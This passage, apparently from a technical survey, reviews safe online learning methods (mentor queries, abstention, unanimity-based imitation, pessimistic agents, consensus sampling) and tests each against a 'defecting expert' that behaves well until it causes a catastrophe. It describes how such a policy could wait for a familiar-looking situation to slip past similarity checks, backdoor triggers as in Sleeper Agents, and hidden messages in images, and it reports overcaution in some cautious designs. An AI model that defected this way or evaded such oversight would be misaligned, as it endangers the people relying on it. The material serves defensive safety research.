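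Over many rounds, a small risk per round lowers the product of the payoffs much more than their average. With a risk of 0.01 percent per round, the average payoff is 0.9999, but the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. To survive all 10,000 rounds with 99 percent probability, the learner needs a risk of about one in a million per round.

An ordinary regret bound is far too weak for this purpose. The Hedge bound of 107 allows an average regret of 0.011 per round. If that were an extra risk of catastrophe in each round, the learner would survive 100 rounds only about a third of the time, and 10,000 rounds almost never. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows, not just the regret per round. The total is smaller for longer games because a designer who plans for one chooses more cautious settings from the start.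 It doesn't fall during a game.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who follows a fixed policy and shows the learner what to do in the current situation.

In the 2024 version of the paper, regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. This measure is uninformative if the mentor is likely to fail too. If the mentor has a 1 percent chance of survival and the learner has a 0.01 percent chance, the regret is only 0.0099, although the learner is a hundred times less likely to survive. In their conference slides, Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead use the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is 4.6 in this case.

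### Why a few questions are not enough

A mentor doesn't solve the problem if the learner rarely asks for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides a line of possible inputs into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections and the risky action has an average risk of 0.025 percent. A learner that asks 100 questions in 10,000 rounds leaves at least 900 sections unexplored. It has to guess in about nine rounds out of ten, and half of its guesses are wrong. After about 4,500 wrong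 guesses, its chance of survival is 32 percent.

A longer game makes this worse. In a game of a million rounds with 10,000 sections, the learner asks 1,000 questions, ten times as many as before, and the average risk of a wrong action falls to 0.0025 percent. Yet the learner survives only about once in 77,000 games.

### When one answer covers similar cases

To do better, the learner must be able to apply an answer to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If x is the current input and x′ an earlier one, then using the mentor's action for x′ changes the payoff by at most

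L × (the distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.01, borrowing the old answer adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

Whether this assumption holds depends on how the system describes its inputs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply just above 3 mm, a description based only on size would violate the assumption. A better description would place the two cases far apart.

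Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that this is impossible even for policies that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

### The algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

Here the "experts" are candidate policies for predicting what the mentor would do. A policy's loss is 0 if it agrees with the mentor and 1 if it doesn't, so a single answer reveals the loss of every policy. The 2025 extension gives the algorithm in a general form, which works as follows in each round:

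1. An ordinary online learning algorithm, such as Hedge, uses the candidate policies to propose an action.
2. The learner searches its stored answers for a similar input, within a distance ε, for which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is none, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. If there is one, the learner takes the proposed action. In a random share of these rounds it also asks the mentor, to find out which policies predict correctly.

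The random checks limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, and the similarity test ensures that each departure raises the probability of catastrophe by at most Lε. The total increase is therefore at most Lε times the expected number of departures.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that satisfies one of two conditions.

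One condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose every input. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when one policy in the class is always right. With ten policies and two actions, the dimension is at most 3, because a learner that follows the majority can discard at least half of the remaining policies after each mistake.

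The alternative is to assume that the policy class has a finite VC dimension and the adversary is smooth. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for policies of the form "act if the reading is above some cutoff". Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing readings between the cutoffs that are still possible. A smooth adversary can't choose inputs that precisely, because it only chooses a probability distribution for each input, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region that covers 0.1 percent of all inputs can have a probability of at most 1 percent.

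The table applies the formulas from the 2025 extension to ten policies and two actions, with L = 1 and each input described by a single number between 0 and 1.

| Rounds | Similarity threshold ε | Random checks | Expected mistakes, at most | Extra probability of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 30 | 30% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 million | 300 | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1 billion | 3,000 | 0.3% |

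The similarity test adds about 200 queries in the first row, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee improves slowly with the length of the game and is weak for a game of 10,000 rounds.

The guarantee is much weaker when the input is described by more than one number. With n numbers, the share of rounds with random checks is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. For n = 10, that share is 66 percent over 10,000 rounds, and reducing it to 1 percent would take 10⁴⁴ rounds.

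### Extending the guarantee to lasting effects

The guarantee so far compares the learner with a mentor who faces the same sequence of inputs. But in the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner's first action determines which inputs it sees afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore let the learner and the mentor start from the same state and each follow their own path. Regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

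The proof builds on existing algorithms in three steps:

1. Take any algorithm that learns from feedback in every round, and give it feedback in only k randomly chosen rounds. This multiplies its limit on mistakes by about T/k.
2. Add the similarity test, so that each mistake costs little.
3. Show that the resulting learner also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any further change to the algorithm.

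The last step applies local generalisation to the probabilities of reaching each next state. A learner that rarely departs from the mentor's choices, and only where this makes little difference, will probably end up in the same kinds of situations as the mentor. If the extra probability of catastrophe is at most δ for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, then being in worse situations reduces the learner's payoff by at most δ per round, or δT in total.

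With the numbers in the first row of the table, regret is at most 30 + 10,000 × 0.3, or about 3,030 out of a possible 10,000. In general, both regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this grows only slightly more slowly than T when n is large, and they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It assumes that the learner sees the complete state, knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and measures similarity perfectly.

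### Kosoy's earlier method

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps in 2019, using an advisor who can take over individual decisions. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each block of rounds, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and plans to follow the best policy for it.
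2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the learner hands the decision to the advisor.
3. It updates the probabilities from what it observes, and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

The check in step 2 works because the theorem assumes the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe.

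The learner can do much better than the advisor as long as the advisor takes the best action with some minimum probability, such as 10 percent. By contrast, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues only guarantee performance close to the mentor's.

Kosoy's setting discounts later rewards, so the game's effective length, H, depends on the discount rate. Regret is of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegated decisions is of order H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, but they leave out large factors. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who is right 10 percent of the time, the regret bound exceeds the maximum possible regret until H is about 28 million, even with favourable values for the remaining constants.

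The method also requires finitely many states and hypotheses. With finitely many states, a learner could in principle ask about each one, but a system that reads emails or medical records may never see exactly the same input twice.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor and give the learner a safe way to do nothing. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits by following an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

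The existing policy works well on one familiar input, which Liaw and Plaut place at the origin. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The expected reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so nearby inputs have similar expected rewards.

Many bandit algorithms start by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that a single careless first action can make expected regret infinite. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × distance, and the chance that an input lies farther away than R is 1/R for any R above 1. Inputs ten times as far away are about ten times as rare, but the loss from committing on them is about ten times as large. Each tenfold range of distances therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss. There are infinitely many such ranges, so a learner that commits in the first round without looking at the input has an infinite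 expected loss.

Caution fails if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T = 10,000, L = 1, and committing earns either 1 every time or −9,999 every time. A learner that commits once to find out risks losing 9,999 in that round, while one that never commits risks missing a reward of 1 in all 10,000 rounds. If the two cases are equally likely, expected regret is about 5,000 whatever the learner does, and it grows in proportion to T.

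Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only where a mistake would be affordable:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of values that describe an input.
3. Within each cube, it commits until the results show that committing loses on average, after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

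For T = 10,000 the radius is about 9.2, so with L = 1 a commitment inside the region can lose only about 9 on average. When each input has one value, there are roughly 400 cubes and the learner has time to test them, but with ten values there are more than 20 trillion, so almost every input lands in a cube the learner has never tried.

The main term of the regret bound is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1), where T is the number of rounds. Even when each input is a single number (n = 1), this term exceeds T in games shorter than about 25 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. A learner that always abstained would have a better guarantee in those games, because its regret can't exceed T.

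The remaining part of the bound is the expected number of inputs outside the trusted region. In the example where the chance of exceeding R is 1/R, that is about 1,090 of 10,000 rounds. The learner gives up at most 1 point in each of those 1,090 rounds.

The theorem assumes that inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, and its setting has no permanent traps. Liaw and Plaut note that a long enough game would make up for any given loss, so their catastrophes are irreparable only when the game's length T is fixed.

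### Language models that can quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of abstention on 12 language models. The models carried out 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. In one task, a user asked the model to give a delivery person access to the house, but several people could have matched the name.

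Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

Under the stronger instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12 percent, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned all the scores. The researchers set up the simulated tools to make failures likely, so quitting could have a greater downside in routine work.

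These results show that instructions can make a well-meaning model more careful when a request is unclear. They don't apply to a defecting expert, because the model itself decides whether to quit.

### A defecting expert at a familiar moment

Asking the mentor about unfamiliar inputs protects against some defections. Suppose one of the ten policies is the defecting expert and has nearly all the weight by round 5,001. If the mentor has never chosen the harmful action in a similar situation, the learner asks, the mentor chooses something else, and nothing is lost. The policy's high weight doesn't prevent this, because the similarity test depends on the input and the action, not on the policy's record.

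A defecting expert that understands the test would wait for a situation that looks familiar. Suppose the mentor safely chose the same action for an input 0.01 away. If local generalisation holds with L = 1, the action now adds at most 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, which is already an expected loss of up to 10,000. But if the action is certain to cause the catastrophe, L must be at least 100. The limit on the extra probability of catastrophe then rises from 0.3 to 30, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

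The algorithm doesn't use L, so it would behave the same way in both cases. Random checks would cover round 5,001 only one time in ten. They would prevent the loss only if the learner waited for the mentor's answer and followed it, which the 2025 version does not require. Even with that requirement, the expected loss would be about 900,000.

The malicious update to postmark-mcp was a situation of this kind. An assistant made the same request to send an email before and after the update, so a test that compared requests would have shown nothing unusual. In *Sleeper Agents*, changing the year in the prompt triggered insecure code, and the two prompts would be almost identical by most measures of similarity. The learner could still detect the difference in the code, but only if its description of an action distinguished secure from insecure code.

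Other cautious methods have the same limit. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can avoid causing unprecedented events with high probability, but the guarantee doesn't cover a harmful act that the learner classes with past events. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm keeps committing in a cube where the results have been good, so it also trusts a record. If L were really 1, a loss of 1,000,000 could only occur about a million units from the origin, far outside the trusted radius of 9.2. An expert could cause that loss inside the region only if L were more than 100,000.

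The designer should therefore base the similarity measure on what an action could cause, not just on how the situation looks. If the description includes the amount of money at risk or the access an action would give, round 5,001 is far from every earlier round, and the learner asks for help. Designing such a measure requires the same knowledge of the stakes as setting an exposure limit. The description must also come from a source the expert can't influence, or the expert could make a dangerous decision look routine.

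### The mentor's time and mistakes

Queries don't count towards regret in these theorems, so an assessor has to work out separately how much of the mentor's time they take. In the example with 10,000 rounds and one value per input, the learner makes roughly 1,200 queries. At two minutes each, that is 40 hours of the mentor's time, compared with 333 hours for supervising every round. With ten values per input, the random checks alone take about 219 hours.

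The learner needs an answer about an unfamiliar input before it acts, and some decisions don't allow enough time to get one. The random checks can be answered later, because the learner uses them only to improve its predictions. Liaw and Plaut add that providing a human supervisor for every system may become impractical as the number of deployed systems grows.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor's choices carry a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe in each round, the mentor has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and a learner that matches the mentor perfectly has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

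The theorems assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the mentor's occasional slips are a separate problem. If the mentor answers one question in 1,000 wrongly and the learner stores 200 answers, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one stored answer is wrong. The wrong action will then pass the similarity test whenever a similar input appears, and a defecting expert could wait for such an input before recommending it.

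Kosoy's method is vulnerable to the same kind of error. It treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, so an advisor with even a tiny probability of entering a trap violates the theorem's assumption.

Asking two mentors before storing each answer would reduce the chance that any of the 200 answers is wrong to about 0.02 percent, if the mentors' mistakes were independent. But an expert that can make a harmful action look harmless may well mislead both mentors.

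## Act only when all plausible policies agree

A learner that asks only about unfamiliar inputs can still follow a harmful recommendation in a situation that looks routine. It can avoid this by acting only when every policy that might be right recommends the same action, and querying the mentor otherwise.

### Three mistakes or nine queries

Suppose ten deterministic policies each recommend one of two actions in every round. One policy is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. The halving algorithm follows the majority and drops every policy that is wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining policies, so the first leaves at most five, the second at most two, and the third only the right one. The learner therefore makes at most three mistakes.

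Three mistakes in 10,000 rounds would be an excellent result if each caused a loss of at most 1. But one of the three could cause a loss of 1,000,000, for example if six policies share a fault and outvote the other four in round 5,001.

The learner now acts on its own only when all the remaining policies agree. If they disagree, it queries the mentor, follows the answer, and drops every policy that recommended something else. It makes no mistakes, because the right policy is never dropped and so any unanimous recommendation is correct. It makes at most nine queries, because each one eliminates at least one of the nine wrong policies.

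The second method comes from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which named this kind of learning KWIK. In each round, a KWIK learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and observe the correct answer. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. An adversary may choose the inputs, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

Avoiding every mistake can require many queries. With 1,000 policies, halving makes at most 9 mistakes, while the unanimous learner may need 999 queries. Li and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the learner must learn a rule that is true only if every condition on an unknown list holds. With 40 possible conditions, a learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million queries.

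The KWIK method also needs more observations when the mentor acts randomly. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a biased coin, the method needs about 26,500 observations to estimate the bias to within 1 percentage point with 99 percent confidence.

### An imitator that uses the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend unanimity to mentors who act partly at random, in environments that never reset. Their learner tries to act as the mentor would. It starts with a finite or countably infinite list of policies that the mentor might be following, and gives each a prior probability. In each round it does the following:

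1. It ranks the policies by their posterior probability, which is the prior updated by Bayes' rule on the mentor's answers so far.
2. It keeps a policy in the "top set" if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that policy and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability.
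4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it queries the mentor, who chooses the action.

Suppose four policies have posteriors of 0.9, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and α is 0.01. The first three stay in the top set. The fourth is excluded because its posterior is 0.5 percent of the total. If the first three give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and give action B the rest, the lowest probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The learner takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and queries with the remaining 0.3.

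The posteriors correspond to Hedge's weights. Bayes' rule is Hedge with a learning rate of 1 when a policy's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the mentor's action. But here the weights determine only which policies are in the top set. Within that set, a policy with 90 percent of the weight has no more influence than one with 1.5 percent.

With ten equally likely deterministic policies and α at 0.1 or less, the method is the same as the unanimous learner.

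### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume that the mentor's true policy is on the list. Call its prior probability w.

By Theorem 2, the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With ten equally likely policies and α = 0.001, that probability is at least 99 percent. This holds because 1 divided by the true policy's posterior never rises on average. It starts at 10, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 percent. Until it does, the true policy has a posterior above 0.001, which is enough to stay in the top set.

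Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θ is the probability of a query in a given round, then the sum of θ³ over all rounds is, on average, at most

S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite however long the game lasts, the query probability must tend to zero, though the total number of queries may keep growing. With two actions and the numbers above, S is about 500 billion. The resulting limit on the number of queries is lower than the number of rounds only in games longer than about 500 billion rounds.

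Theorem 5 concerns harmful events. Let p be the probability of some event within t rounds if the mentor had chosen every action. When the learner acts instead, the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

t²S / [log(t²S / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) S^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

This bound falls towards zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1 divided by the cube of log(1/p). Over 10,000 rounds in the running example, it drops below 1 only if p is smaller than one in 10^1,000,000. It therefore gives no information about any event that the mentor has a realistic chance of causing. The theorem also assumes that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to whether the learner or the mentor chose an action.

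The algorithm implies a much better limit for a single decision. While the true policy is in the top set, the probability that the learner takes an action without querying is at most the mentor's probability of taking it. A query can add at most the same amount again. So if the mentor would take the harmful action in round 5,001 with probability one in a million, the system takes it with probability at most two in a million, for an expected loss of at most 2. Theorem 5 is weaker because it covers whole histories, in which small differences can build up and lead to situations the mentor would never have reached.

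Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, choosing four features at random with probabilities that suit each client. The learner considers about half a million possible policies, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't fit their preferences, and some quit after a single restaurant that lacks a feature they insist on. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner queried the mentor about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. A client needed a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the mentor handled roughly 4 percent of the recommendations.

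Theorem 1 bounds the sum of cubed query probabilities in this simulation at about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the actual sum was at most about 487. The method can therefore perform far better than its guarantee, at least in a simple environment where the assumptions hold exactly.

### A lone defection triggers a query

This method deals directly with the defecting expert. Suppose that by round 5,001 the defecting policy has a posterior of 0.9998 and the right policy has 0.0002. If α is 0.00001, both are in the top set. The defecting policy gives the harmful action a probability of 1 and the safe action 0, while the right policy gives the harmful action 0. The lowest probability for each action is therefore 0, so the learner is certain to query the mentor. The mentor chooses the safe action, and the defecting policy's posterior falls to zero.

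Under Hedge, the same weights would make the loss almost certain. When all plausible policies must agree, neither a good record nor waiting for a familiar situation helps the defecting policy. The designer doesn't have to recognize high stakes, and the mentor only has to choose a safe action, without having to find the fault in a harmful one.

The learner gives up the chance to do better than the mentor, because an expert that finds a better action triggers a query just as a defecting expert does.

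Averaging the policies' recommendations would not give this protection, even if the average predicts the mentor well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model for good results but penalize it for straying from a trusted "base" model. If the base model is a Bayesian average, it must give some probability to actions the mentor would never take, because it can't yet rule them out in a new situation. Suppose it gives a harmful action a probability of 2 percent. The standard penalty for taking that action with certainty is only ln 50, or about 3.9, and a large enough reward outweighs it. If the base model instead used the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives the action, that probability would be zero and the penalty would be infinite.

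The researchers trained a language model with the open model Mixtral as the base. Mixtral did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose the 2022 imitator as a safer base, but could not test it because it requires too much computation.

### When the right policy is missing or drops out

The assumption that the right policy is on the list is called realizability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be met in many real settings, since a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. They suggest that a good approximation might be enough, but they don't prove it.

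Unanimity can't guarantee safety unless at least one of the policies is right. If all ten policies recommend the harmful action in round 5,001, the learner takes it without making a query. Ordinary regret has the same limitation, since it is zero when every expert defects.

A list of good but imperfect policies also leads to many queries. Suppose each of the ten matches the mentor in 95 percent of rounds, with independent errors. All ten match in about 60 percent of rounds, so the learner would query about 4,000 times in 10,000 rounds. Dropping each policy after its first error would soon empty the list.

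Even if the list contains a right policy, the designer has to choose an α well below w, the prior probability of that policy, and usually doesn't know w. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w. The table shows the trade-off for ten equally likely policies and two actions. The third column assumes the worst case, in which losing the right policy always leads to the catastrophe.

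| α | Chance that the right policy ever drops out, at most | Expected loss from this, at most | S, the limit in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 10,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0001% | 1 | 5 × 10²³ |

Because α has to shrink along with w, S grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. Going from ten to 1,000 equally likely policies, with the same chance of losing the right one, multiplies S by about 100 million but less than doubles the Hedge bound.

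Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness. They suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This helps if many wrong policies make early mistakes, but it barely helps if the wrong policies match the mentor until they defect.

In practice, most queries would have nothing to do with defection. In the restaurant simulation, the hardest thing to learn was whether the mentor chose a feature one time in three or two times in three. Each answer doubles or halves the odds in favor of the correct rate, for an average gain of a third of a doubling. Reducing the probability of the wrong rate below 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 46.5 doublings, or 140 answers per client. Three clients therefore need 420 answers, which account for most of the 487 queries. The method can't distinguish harmless differences in style from dangerous differences, so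 it queries the mentor about both.

### The debate on the Alignment Forum

Michael Cohen (2021) presented the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a February 2021 post on the Alignment Forum that preceded the journal version. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't select a model with aims of its own, including one that behaves well until it can defect.

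Christiano replied with a difficult case in which there are N policies, one of them right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. In one decision, all the wrong policies recommend the same catastrophic action. In each of the others, a single wrong policy recommends against the right action. The policies always split N − 1 to 1, and the lone dissenter is right in only one decision. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query about N times. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas many bounds in learning theory grow only with log(1/w).

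Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case, and that the bound in the paper was worse. But he thought the case unrealistic, because most wrong policies would soon make ordinary mistakes and drop out. After that, the number of queries would depend on how much prior probability the treacherous policies have compared with the right one. A treacherous policy with a thousand times the weight of the right one still takes only one query to stop, so the danger comes from having many such policies.

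Christiano was not reassured, arguing that if a complete description of a model takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the right model took 100 bits more to describe than an effective treacherous one. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, the treacherous model would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the right model's prior probability. A number of queries proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that the right model would be simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute the right answer and also determine when to defect. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for example if it generates that part from a compressed description. Neither had a proof, and the method's practical value depends heavily on who is right.

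Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that makes fewer queries. It assumes that policies are deterministic, that the malign ones have a total prior probability of at most ε, and that the right one has a prior of at least δ. The learner compares two answers by adding up the prior probability of the policies that support each, counting only those that have made no mistakes so far. It acts if one answer leads by more than ε or the other has no support, and otherwise it queries. The malign policies then have too little prior probability to change the result. The number of queries is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 17 before constant factors.

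This rule is a majority vote with a safety margin. It doesn't make a query for every small disagreement, but it assumes that the honest policies are safe to follow even when some of them are wrong. Christiano accepted that it settled how many queries are needed for deterministic mentors, but he still gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

Evan Hubinger asked what would happen if the treacherous policies cooperated, imitating the mentor perfectly until the right policy had dropped out of the top set and then all defecting at once. The top policies would all agree, so the learner would not query. Cohen replied that this won't happen if α is low enough. Theorem 2 supports his reply, since it limits the chance that the right policy ever drops out, whatever the other policies do. However, it is hard to set α low enough without knowing w, and a lower α requires more queries.

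Hubinger also questioned whether the result would carry over to neural networks, because gradient descent produces one network, not a ranked list of possible policies. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger worried that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they could share the same fault.

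Cohen and Hutter (2025) return to this dispute in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reject several arguments for expecting advanced imitators of humans to cause extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues about deceptive models.

### Pessimism about the world and about harm

A learner can apply the same caution to its beliefs about the world, and so can do better than its mentor. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* uses world-models to predict the results of its actions. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. If a model with probability 0.9 predicts that a policy will go well, and another with probability 0.08 predicts a disaster, the agent keeps both models and judges the policy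 by the disaster. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better than this pessimistic plan. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of a large loss. With L = 100 and a steady reward of 0.9, a plan that might raise the reward to 1 isn't worth trying if it has more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to −100 instead. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

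Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The agent's regret against the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), and if a kind of event is simple to describe, the agent's own policy never causes it before a mentor has. The mentors' share of actions falls very slowly, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, they still choose about 88 percent of actions around round 10,000 under the theorem's schedule.

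*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a top set of plausible theories to estimate the danger of a proposed action. Averaging the theories' estimates can hide a high estimate from the correct theory, so the method takes the highest one as its cautious estimate. Suppose one theory in the set has 98 percent of the posterior and puts the chance of harm at 0.01 percent, while another has 2 percent and puts it at 90 percent. The average is about 1.8 percent, but the cautious estimate is 90 percent. If α is below δ times the prior of the correct theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate is never below the true risk.

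This approach may also help with false records. Suppose one theory defines harm by what actually happens and another by what the records show. The two make the same predictions until someone first tampers with the records, so both are likely to stay in the top set if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the system can refuse an action that would lead to tampering.

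The same caution can make a system useless. The researchers tested their method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, where too high a reward caused an explosion. With a small α, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the harm estimates.

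### Agreement among neural networks

Full Bayesian calculations are out of reach for large neural networks, but a designer can compare a few separately trained ones. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this with models that can report how likely they were to produce a given output. The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts:

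1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If R attempts produce no accepted output, abstain.

With consensus sampling, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, there might be three models, two of them safe, with R = 10 and a loss of 1,000,000 from a harmful output. If the third model is certain to produce that output in round 5,001, and each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, following a model chosen at random would give an expected loss of more than 333,000 in that round, compared with at most 10 under consensus sampling.

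The method needs no mentor and no exact model of one, but the safe models must often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. In this example, the method abstains about once in 1,000 tries if the two safe models behave identically, and 95 percent of the time if their outputs overlap by only 1 percent. Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. They illustrate the method with image generation, where one model might hide a message in a normal-looking picture. An attacker using a hidden trigger would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

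*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) finds that the protection becomes much weaker when an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes recording how often each model's outputs are accepted, and excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

Agreement between networks can also be poor evidence that they are right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which all eight candidate answers from language models agreed. On one set of exam questions, the models' final agreement distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.512, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A measure based on how the agreement had formed scored 0.696. Presenting evidence against the agreed answer overturned 14 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers but only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the correct ones.

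These were honest mistakes rather than defections, but a unanimity rule fails in the same way when all the policies share a fault. If the ten experts in the running example were networks with the same base model or similar training data, an assessor would need separate evidence that at least one of them would disagree in round 5,001.
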